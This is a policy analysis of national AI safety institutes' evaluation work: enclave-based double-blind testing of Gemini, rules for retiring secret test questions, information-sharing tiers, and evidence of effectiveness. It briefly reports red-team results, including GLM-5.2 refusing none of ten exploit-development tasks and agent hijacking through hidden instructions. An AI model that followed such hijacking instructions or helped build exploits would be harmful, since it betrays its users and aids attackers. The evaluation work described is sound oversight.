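The road map has four phases but sets no dates, because the pace depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part. In the first phase, NIST will accept very few additional tests and models while it works out procedures with outside partners. The second phase adds a small number of tests and models and a wider range of tasks, the third adds a large number, and the fourth is for continuous growth. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks and a fully automated process.

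NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tasks, all of which involve analysing images. The first concerns quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons.

| Task | What the model has to do | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Estimate whether a measurement shows a double dot, a single dot or none | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genome variant curation | Assess an image of a small region of the genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
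| Public safety event recognition | Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost |

The first results cover only an open-source model from autumn 2025, which NIST calls Example Model 1. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives it an average error rate of 0.5606 on the genome task, with a 95% interval of 0.5492 to 0.5721. If this measure is the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate, as its name suggests, random guessing would score 0.5, so the model did slightly worse than chance. On the public safety task its detection cost was 0.0688, with an interval of 0.0309 to 0.104. Lower is better, but this measure weights false alarms and misses differently, so readers would need to know those weights, and what a model that always answered "no" would score, to interpret the figure.

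These results show that NIST can run the tests, but not whether developers will submit their leading closed models. The programme does not yet cover dangerous capabilities, and NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. NIST also promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not secret. However, the road map lists adequate security for such data among the goals for the finished programme, so a provider with sensitive questions should ask which protections are already in place.

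### How secure hardware protects both sides

With an enclave, neither party has to show its secrets to the other or to a third party's staff. The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. The chip also produces a signed hash, a short fingerprint of the software running inside. Anyone can use the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine chip. This check, called attestation, lets two parties confirm that the enclave is running the software they agreed on before they send it anything.

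Early enclaves had too little memory for AI models. *Attestable Audits* (2025) explains that newer ones can hold a whole virtual machine, which has made running models in them more practical.

UK AISI and Anthropic tried the approach in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. In place of a secret model and secret test questions, they used GPT-2, an old open model, and five rows from a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The trial protected no real secrets and left the model's architecture visible, but it showed that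 agreeing on a test was likely to take longer than running it.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests of this kind in which both sides kept information secret. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first, using unreleased prompts from MLCommons. Singapore's institute then tested it with its own prompts. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the submission and approval of files and code.

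Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in a technical report:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, while the evaluator gathers the questions and its own code.
2. One party rents and starts the enclave. This lets it switch the enclave off but gives it no other privilege.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and questions to develop against.
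5. Each party uploads its secret files and its code, and may black out passages of code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. A program checks that the hidden passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the code and releases the results to whichever of them they have agreed on.

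The enclave was a virtual machine on Google's own cloud, with Intel's memory encryption and one NVIDIA H100 chip. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the outputs, which its staff then graded. The Singaporean prompts were meant to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

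Trask and colleagues publish no scores and don't give the number of prompts, so the tests provide no public evidence of how safe the model is. Their main finding is that separate organisations could complete such a test using assets they wanted to protect. The report puts the loss of computing speed at under 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from measurements in the pilots. It identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck but doesn't state how long they took.

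### What the evaluators still had to trust

The usual case for an enclave is that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to read the data. In these tests Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, so the evaluators were hiding their prompts from the company whose machines they were using. Enclaves are designed to withstand an untrustworthy operator, so this doesn't defeat the purpose. But the evaluators had to rely on Google in three ways that a stricter set-up would avoid:

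- Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering work. The parties therefore couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system but can't rebuild it and get the same fingerprint, because the build requires private signing keys.
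- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Both sides also had to trust the chip makers, whose lowest-level software is closed.

Based on the technical report, Google could probably have seen the evaluator's test prompts only through a serious flaw or by deliberately subverting its own code or verification service. This is a weaker claim than that of Isaac and colleagues, who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The arrangement is still an improvement on a no-logging promise, because an ordinary server log would no longer be enough to leak the questions.

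Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an audit of another enclave system, reports 28 issues, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking its software fingerprint. An insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those settings to run malicious code while the fingerprint still looked correct. Before an institute sends dangerous questions into an enclave, it should have outside specialists audit the whole system. It should also prefer a cloud provider that doesn't own the model, such as Microsoft in the 2024 trial.

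The method also has to work for much larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone. In 2024, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of traffic between chips could reveal details of a model, and that researchers would have to solve this problem before using large clusters.

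If they do, enclaves could help institutes detect contamination as well as keep questions secret. The evaluator's code runs beside the model, so with the developer's approval it could read token probabilities and run grey-box contamination tests that the developer's ordinary interface doesn't allow.

### Problems that secrecy doesn't solve

Running test questions in an enclave doesn't undo earlier exposure if an institute has already sent them through an ordinary interface. AVERI's use of prompts that no model had processed was therefore as important as the hardware.

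Secret test questions can still be unrepresentative. A hidden test of cyber skills may contain only one kind of task, or tasks far easier than a real attack, and fewer people can notice these flaws when the questions are secret.

Repeated use makes a test less reliable even if nobody sees the questions, because developers can learn from the scores. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading developer tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best result. Suppose a developer did this on a secret test of 200 questions with 27 equally good variants, each with a true accuracy of 80%. If luck affected each score independently, the published score would average nearly 86%, almost six points too high, even though no question had leaked.

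Secrecy also makes a test harder for outsiders to check, so few people could spot a mistake like the wrong file name in the third joint exercise. An institute can ask a second institute to review the questions under the same secrecy. It can also publish a hash of the question file before testing starts. When it later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the questions haven't changed.

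### When to retire a question

Neither the Canadian proposal nor the report on the Gemini tests includes a rule for retiring questions. A workable rule starts with a log of every use, recording the date, the model, the developer and whether the question left the institute's control. The institute would then retire questions in four situations:

- **A developer's servers have received the question as plain text.** The institute stops using it for that developer's later models, even if a contract forbids logging. It can still use the question for models that finished training before that date.
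- **The question or a close variant appears in public, or a model reproduces its unusual wording.** The institute stops using it for every developer's new models.
- **A developer has received three scores from the same set.** The institute gives that developer's next model a new set. With 200 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, picking the best of three equally good variants adds about 2.4 points on average, compared with nearly six for the best of 27.
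- **Almost every current model answers the question correctly.** The institute drops it from comparisons of leading models.

Questions that an institute has used only on its own computers or in a secure enclave don't count as exposed, but the limit on scores still applies to them. The limit of three is a judgement, and an institute with thousands of questions in each set could allow more.

Under this rule, an institute that has 3,000 secret questions and sends every developer the same 300 new questions in each round through an ordinary interface can run ten rounds. If it tests every three months, it will run out in two and a half years. It should therefore write replacements continuously and use questions that are expensive to produce only in enclaves and on open-weight models.

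The institute should draw new question sets at random from one large reserve, to keep their difficulty comparable. When the reserve runs out and writers add new questions, the institute can run the old and new sets on several open-weight models it has saved. Their weights don't change, so a clear shift in their scores would point to a change in difficulty. The institute should then publish the retired questions and answers, unless they could help someone cause harm, so that outsiders can check the test and its scores.

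## Choosing what institutes share and with whom

Nobody abroad can check an institute's work if it shares nothing, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Institutes therefore have to decide what to share, and with whom, item by item.

| What is shared | Benefit | Main risk | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Partners can run the same test without rebuilding it | A bug spreads to every user; some code contains attack tools | The public, without the attack tools |
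| Protocols | Others can repeat and criticise the test | Elicitation steps can help people misuse a model | The public for most tests; trusted bodies for elicitation in dangerous fields |
| Scores | Countries without access learn what a model can do | Early results can reveal a developer's plans or draw attackers to a model | The public after release; before that, only bodies the developer has agreed to |
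| Full logs | Partners can find scoring errors and cheating | Logs contain test questions, harmful answers and sometimes trade secrets | Trusted bodies, with the developer's consent for closed models |
| Test questions | Partners can test models that only they can reach | Contamination; dangerous content | Trusted bodies |
| Known weaknesses | The developer can fix them | Attackers can use them until then | The developer first, then trusted bodies, and the public after a fix |
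| Staff | They pass on skills that no document records | They may carry secrets between developers or governments | Partner institutes, after security checks |

Sharing logs can inadvertently reveal trade secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that token probabilities can let an evaluator work out a model's size and parts of its design. An institute with grey-box access that shares its complete logs may therefore reveal these details to its partner. It can remove the probabilities first, but then the partner can't use them to check for contamination.

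Staff pose a similar problem, because people who have examined several companies' models can pass on what they learned without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, and they expect ordinary precautions such as confidentiality agreements, expiring accounts, and records of who opened which file to deal with most of the risk. But their argument concerns evaluators whom a developer has chosen to admit, and involving a second institute adds people the developer may never have vetted.

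### Three audiences

Canadian AISI's post on what evaluators should share, which ISED published, starts from a presumption of openness and distinguishes three audiences:

- The public should get enough information to understand a result, but not enough to misuse a model.
- Trusted bodies, such as governments, evaluation networks and independent overseers, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls.
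- Developers may need detailed findings, including weaknesses, to make their models safer.

The order in which these audiences should get information depends on what it is. A developer should be the first to hear about a weakness, because it can fix the problem, but the last to receive secret test questions, because it could train on them.

Some datasets are too dangerous to publish, such as those with questions about making weapons. The Canadian post advises evaluators to describe how they built and checked such a dataset, and perhaps to add invented examples. Readers can then judge the design of the test, although they can't repeat it.

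*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share...* (Thurnherr, 2025) focuses on the British and American institutes. They have unusually direct access to leading developers, so they have the most to offer the other members and the most to lose from a leak. For any information that would be useful to share, the paper proposes checking whether it could contain a company's sensitive or proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security.

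| Thurnherr's category | Answers to the two checks | What to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | No to both | Share with the whole Network | Evaluation standards, software such as Inspect, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
| "Gray Area" | Unclear on at least one, yes to neither | Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, risk forecasts, results for models already released |
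| "High Trust" | Yes to at least one | Keep from the Network for now, but perhaps share with one ally | Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at developers |

Institutes have reason to be cautious about sharing widely, because each additional partner raises the chance of a leak. If one partner has a 2% chance of leaking a file in a year, the chance of at least one leak among ten such partners is about 18%, assuming their leaks are independent. An institute could also lose its access to models after a leak, because most institutes can't compel a developer to keep cooperating.

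Thurnherr's categories are broad, and the paper calls for finer ones. Once a model is on sale, results from a school mathematics test and a weapons knowledge test both fall into the grey area, though only the weapons results need much thought before an institute shares them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, has drawn finer lines for one field. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from biology tests as follows:

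| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, main findings, limitations and safe example tasks |
| 2 | Trusted networks of experts, agencies and developers | Full accounts of how an attack might happen, detailed methods, and how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the risk | Specific weaknesses, training data and private datasets |

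The second tier makes results harder to repeat, because a score depends heavily on elicitation and the public doesn't see how the testers did it. The Forum's experts disagreed about this, and many wanted to publish the details. As a compromise, the brief suggests publishing the general approach and the number of hours spent, which at least shows how much effort the testers made.

The Forum and Canadian AISI also differ on who should receive a working jailbreak. The Canadian post would let evaluators send it securely to developers or to government bodies such as the Network's members. The Forum would restrict it to those who need it for a decision until the developer has fixed the fault or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. The Forum's rule makes sense when the jailbreak works on only one model and the recipient can do nothing about it. But a jailbreak may also work on other models,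 and institutes testing those models need to know. The Forum allows a partial warning, under which trusted bodies learn that a model can be exploited but not which model or how.

An institute should not share private datasets with model developers. The Forum allows evaluators to do this, which suits companies that test their own models but would expose an independent test to contamination.

The Forum's tiers can change with the result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can check the claim. If the model turns out to have the ability, the testers may publish little more than a risk level. Both choices are reasonable, but together they would give the public detailed evidence for reassuring results and very little for alarming ones. An institute can reduce this bias by publishing a list of every test it has run and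 giving trusted bodies the same level of detail whatever the outcome.

### Open publication, agreements and a common pool

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | In use | Code, guidance and scores for released models | Attackers and developers can read everything |
| Agreement between two countries | In use, mostly for exchanges of information | Sensitive findings and staff | Leaves out everyone else |
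| Common pool of secret tests | Proposed in part | Test questions | Nobody but the owner can spot a faulty question |

Open publication has probably done the most so far to make institutes' work compatible. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use UK AISI's Inspect. They want it to become the standard tool for companies as well.

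For material that can't be public, governments can make agreements in pairs. On 13 October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security that dates from May 2024. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) gives both governments the same commitments, with no separate duties for either side:

- **Standards.** They will work on compatible AI security standards and identify priorities for common international ones.
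- **Information.** They will improve their arrangements for sharing information and exchange lessons on making their societies more resilient. Sensitive reports can go through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.
- **Technical work.** They will hold regular exchanges on model capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

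For testers, the firmest of these commitments is the regular exchange on methods. The two sides agreed only to "explore" secondments and joint tests, so neither is obliged to carry out any. The announcement sets no dates or budget, and it doesn't mention logs, test questions or access to models. Canadian AISI would still have to ask for the transcripts behind a British result, and UK AISI could refuse.

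The Five Eyes channels solve a practical problem because the two governments already have rules for handling each other's secrets. But only four of the Network's ten members belong to the alliance. If the members relied on bilateral agreements instead, they would need 45 to cover everyone.

A common pool would let institutes use one another's questions without reading them. A member would send its encrypted questions and scoring code to whichever institute had access to the model, and would get back only the results. No such pool appears to exist. The closest proposal is Canadian AISI's plan for impartial bodies to keep part of each benchmark secret, but it doesn't specify whether the Network's members would run one another's questions, or who would pay. NIST's tests on blind data and the secure hardware from the Gemini tests already provide some of what a pool would need.

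Pooling questions could make results more precise. If a model answers 80% of 100 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 8 points. If ten members contributed 100 questions each, the margin would shrink to about 2.5 points, provided all the questions measured the same ability. Small institutes would also be able to test models that their own governments can't access.

However, the host of a blind test could not notice a mistranslated prompt or a missing file. In the joint exercises, teams found such faults by reading tasks and transcripts. The owner of the questions would have to prove beforehand that every task can be solved, and agree with the developer on which transcripts the owner could see afterwards. Starting with open-weight models would avoid the need for this agreement, because any member can run those models itself.

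### Why institutes hold back

Some members have more to share than others. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities. UK AISI tested it and published an evaluation in April. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) notes that the EU received an offer of access only after talks, and that most other governments had none. An institute in a country without access can offer translators, test questions and knowledge of local law, but not findings about the models that worry its partners most. A White House request in September 2026 to hold back new models showed that even British access depends on developers' goodwill.

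New institutes may take years to build expertise. Germany, which is not a member of the Network in its own right, decided in June 2026 to create one and have it work with partners on common standards. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that by September the government had not settled the institute's mandate or its relationship with other agencies. Four cities were competing to host it.

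Secrecy duties also prevent sharing that both institutes would welcome. An institute that tests an unreleased model usually has to protect the developer's information, and findings about weapons or cyberattacks may be classified. Institutes could solve part of this problem by stating in each access agreement which partners may receive the scores, the logs or a summary, and when.

National interest is harder to address in the terms of a sharing agreement. NIST says that US CAISI will use the Network to advocate for American interests, so partners have reason to ask whether the centre would share damaging results about an American model as willingly as about a Chinese one. They have little evidence either way, because the centre appears to have stopped publishing reports on American models.

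China does not belong to the Network. Other countries can still download and test Chinese open-weight models, so they lose less information about those models than one might expect. But they lack a routine way to compare methods with Chinese testers, ask about training data or examine a Chinese model before release. In May 2026 the US and China said they would reopen government talks on AI safety, which had been on hold since 2024. Chatham House (2026) had argued in March 2026 that both countries put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and that this makes coordination close to impossible. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither superpower. However, it depends on American developers for access, which would make that role difficult.

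None of the arrangements described here obliges a member of the Network to share any particular log, test or result. A member can withdraw from an exchange as soon as it becomes politically awkward, and its partners may not learn what they missed.

### Cooperation among middle powers

Middle powers are countries with some international influence that cannot match the US or China in AI. In April, Reuters reported that Britain planned to cooperate with France, Germany and Canada (*UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In September, 21 countries, without the US or China, called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI oversight*, 2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had discussed an international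 AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts (Karadeglija, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, argues that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. The think tank's June article, which has a fuller plan, describes the Network as a loose group not designed for political action and proposes strengthening it so that members can share threat information and support cross-border response teams in a crisis. Countries would also form groups with companies to exchange warnings, and Switzerland, Singapore or the UK could host confidential channels for emergencies.

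Chatham House argues for bargaining as a bloc because AI companies want governments, as customers, to trust them and want to avoid disruption across whole systems. A bloc could use that leverage to ask for permission for one institute to share its test results with the others, for example. But Chatham House concedes that the next leap in cyber capability is unlikely to come from outside the US or China. A country may decide that a private deal with an American company is worth more than solidarity with countries that have no model to offer. Brookings, a Washington think tank, observes that middle powers still tend to join US-convened frameworks when they have built none of their own, and gives the example of Pax Silica, which covers semiconductors, minerals and energy.

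Some of this cooperation now has a text. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. Four of the governments, those of Canada, France, Japan and the UK, belong to the Network, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains several terms that matter to testers:

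- The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by shared standards and tools.
- They recognise that the Network can help make methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions.
- They agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results.
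- They recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

The promise to publish in a standard format goes further than anything in the UK-Canada announcement. But it could mean very little, because the declaration doesn't define "non-sensitive", set a deadline or say who will run the repository. A signatory could keep the promise by publishing a few harmless scores. The repository would be public, so it can't replace a pool of secret tests.

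The US and China are missing here too. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes Britain's 2027 G20 presidency as a chance to lead on global guardrails, but only if both countries take part. Both belong to the G20, which gives that forum an advantage over the Network and the Paris group. Even if countries agreed on guardrails, institutes would still have to work out which files they may exchange.

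### One method or several

Sharing methods makes scores easier to compare and spares developers from preparing for a different test in every country. Thurnherr argues that it also gives developers less reason to move to wherever standards are weakest. A small institute can use a partner's tested software instead of spending a year writing its own.

The drawback is that institutes using the same method will tend to miss the same things. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" and notes that a strategy becomes harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it. The Canadian AISI adds that aligning methods too rigidly can encourage gaming, since a developer that knows every government will run the same test only has to prepare for that one.

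Suppose three institutes each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If half of each institute's misses come from a flaw in a method they all use, all three will miss it about 10% of the time. Their reports would agree, and a minister could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation.

Disagreement between institutes can expose mistakes. In the first joint exercise, Singapore's initial GSM8K score was 6.5 points below the American one, and the gap led the teams to find faults in answer extraction and token limits. If all three teams had started with the same faulty settings, they would probably have agreed on a score of about 90% and had no reason to look for a mistake.

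Institutes can get most of both benefits by recording results in the same way while using different tests. They would use the same report fields, log format and definitions of success, and run one small common set of tasks to check that their systems give matching results. For the most important questions, at least two institutes would also write their own tasks, do their own elicitation and choose different judges. This takes more work than copying a partner's test, so it makes sense to reserve it for findings that could change a decision, such as a conclusion that a model can't help someone build a weapon.

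## How effective the institutes have been

An institute can offer four kinds of evidence that it is effective: outputs such as tests, reports and software; uptake of those outputs by other organisations; changes developers make to a model because of the institute's findings; and harm prevented by those changes. The public cares most about preventing harm, which is also the hardest to prove.

An institute deserves credit only for the difference it made. If a developer's own staff would have found the same flaw a week later, the institute's contribution was to find it a week sooner. The grades in the table reflect the strength of the public evidence, not the quality of the work.

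| Kind of evidence | Best example | Without the institutes | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | UK AISI has tested over 30 advanced models | Private evaluators would have done some of this, usually with less access | Strong |
| Uptake | Several institutes run their tests in Inspect | They would have used other software or written their own | Moderate for Inspect, weak for written guidance |
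| Changes by developers | OpenAI and Anthropic fixed weaknesses before release | Their own testers would have found some of them | Moderate |
| Harm avoided | No documented case | Unknown | Very weak |

### What the institutes have produced

Britain's institute has the longest record. DSIT (2026), the annual report and accounts of the UK's science department, reports that UK AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers. The department has budgeted £240 million for the institute over the four years to March 2030, or about £60 million a year.

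The number of models an institute has tested does not show how thorough the tests were, because each model counts once whatever the level of testing. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from 2024, describes three levels. A light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. A standard round adds manual work and takes another one to two weeks. The most thorough tests take several weeks.

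For a long time outsiders could check little of this work. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* found only two detailed evaluations of named models, alongside results for 22 anonymous ones. Testers had made 1.8 million attempts to break the anonymous models' safeguards and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. Because the models were not named, companies could not use that figure to choose between products. UK AISI has since become more open, and in 2026 it published named evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

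Private evaluators could have produced some of this, but they would have struggled to match a government's secret intelligence or to persuade developers to turn off a model's cyber filters for a test.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The institutes' most useful public results may be their estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Developers cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, so defenders can use the lag to estimate how long they have before attackers can run similarly capable models without safeguards.

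UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains how the institute estimated a lag of four to seven months. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, then tested it on a simulated company network where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. US CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different cyber benchmarks and also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, the closed model it had equalled on UK AISI's short tasks. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, US CAISI combined nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated a longer lag.

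| Model | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | UK AISI, simulated networks | US CAISI, cyber | US CAISI, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Just under 7 months | About 4 months | About 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | Over 7 months | – | About 8 months |

The British figures make the American ones more credible, because UK AISI has less reason than US CAISI to favour a finding that Chinese models lag behind, which suits the US government. But the two institutes work closely together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected institutes would be.

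A lag in months also doesn't reflect differences in price. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, although DeepSeek made less progress in each. UK AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

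The estimate may not hold for later models either. It compares open models with closed ones released up to February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI has recorded. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model released on 16 July, and the institutes published it before the developer was due to release the weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that leading American models built a complete exploit in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 built none.

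### US CAISI's scores and the developer's own

Z.ai claimed that its model GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 in coding ability. US CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, to check its own set-up. The result also suggests that Z.ai reported those scores accurately.

The disagreement concerned coding. On PortBench, a private benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Claude Opus 4.6. US CAISI calls PortBench uncontaminated, so contamination may have inflated GLM-5.2's scores on public tests. The scores in the table allow a rough check of this explanation. The last two columns compare each rival's odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) with GLM-5.2's, because a gap in percentage points shrinks as scores approach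 100%.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, public | PortBench, private | Odds relative to GLM-5.2, public | Odds relative to GLM-5.2, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 2.8 | 5.6 |

If contamination had inflated only GLM-5.2's public score, GLM-5.2 should trail every rival by more on the private test than on the public one. It trails GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview by more, but its gap to Opus 4.8 doesn't widen. Contamination may have raised the public scores of both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, or some models may be better at rewriting programs than at fixing bugs. The private test is evidence against Z.ai's claim, since the 19-point gap to Opus 4.8 is about three times its standard error, but it doesn't show why the gap exists.

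US CAISI seems to have treated the model fairly. It used Z.ai's recommended settings, including a special prompt for mathematics. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt. It also warned that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

The report's clearest contribution was to test what Z.ai had published no results on, namely cyber ability, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, in which hidden instructions take over an agent. US CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit. Anyone could have downloaded the model and run similar tests, but the centre did so within about a month of the model's release and published the results together.

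US CAISI has examined other Chinese models in the same way. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. No comparable recent series on American models is publicly available.

### Who uses the tools and guidance

The GLM-5.2 assessment is also good evidence that Inspect, the British software, is being used abroad. US CAISI rebuilt one cyber benchmark in Inspect and ran a science benchmark from a ready-made Inspect version. This is stronger evidence than the science department's description of Inspect as "an international reference point". Without Inspect, evaluators would still have had other tools, including Singapore's Moonshot, so its main contribution is probably that more of them now use the same one.

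Other governments have copied the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Their count is slightly high, because the Network has only nine other members and not all of them have a dedicated institute.

There is much less evidence that anyone follows the written guidance, partly because it is so new. Reuel and colleagues counted published results with missing settings. If the guidance works, a repeat of that count in 2027 should show fewer such results.

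For members other than the UK and US, the public record consists mostly of outputs, including the joint exercises, Singapore's part in the double-blind pilots, and posts on method from Canada, France and Singapore. None of these bodies appears to have published a count of weaknesses that developers fixed at its request. The EU AI Office could provide a different kind of evidence because it can order changes, but its enforcement powers are too new to have produced any yet.

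### Weaknesses found and fixed

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI has found "dozens of vulnerabilities" by testing models before release, and cite the science department's accounts for 2025 to 2026. If "dozens" means fewer than a hundred, UK AISI found an average of at most about three in each of the 30 or more models tested. The 62,000 harmful behaviours in Raconteur's article can't be compared directly with this count, because one vulnerability can let through thousands of attacks.

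Ministers have gone further and claimed that developers acted on the findings. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed "a large number" of vulnerabilities before release. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), made a similar claim. Neither source gives the number of fixes.

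According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2025 that they had worked with the British and American institutes to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. This is better evidence than a minister's word because the companies know what they changed, but they also benefit from being seen to cooperate with governments.

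Safeguards have improved over the same period. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) summarises UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on two years of tests. Every system still had weaknesses, and the level of protection varied between companies. Crediting the institute with the improvement would require knowing how much the developers would have done anyway. They employ their own testers, pay outsiders to find flaws, and have commercial reasons to avoid a scandal.

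An institute could publish better evidence without revealing how any attack works. It could report how many weaknesses it found at each level of severity, how many the developer fixed before release, and how many of those fixes passed a second test. To measure its contribution, it could ask the developer to seal a list of known weaknesses before receiving the institute's findings. Comparing the findings with that list would show which were new to the developer.

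### Harm avoided

No public evidence shows that an institute's work prevented a particular attack, accident or death. Such evidence would be hard to obtain even if the institutes were very effective, because an attack that doesn't happen leaves no trace. But governments have made little attempt to look for it. The British science department reports on UK AISI under the heading "technology you can trust", where its only indicator is the share of adults who have recently seen potentially harmful content online. That share was 63% in spring 2022 and 66% in summer 2025, but it does not measure UK AISI's effectiveness.

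Independent assessments are scarce too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call UK AISI "highly effective", but they rely on the vulnerabilities it has found, the use of its tools, its success in recruiting experts and the institutes abroad that have imitated it, none of which measures harm. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, drew on 39 experts, but it examines the security risks of letting outsiders test models, not whether the testing works.

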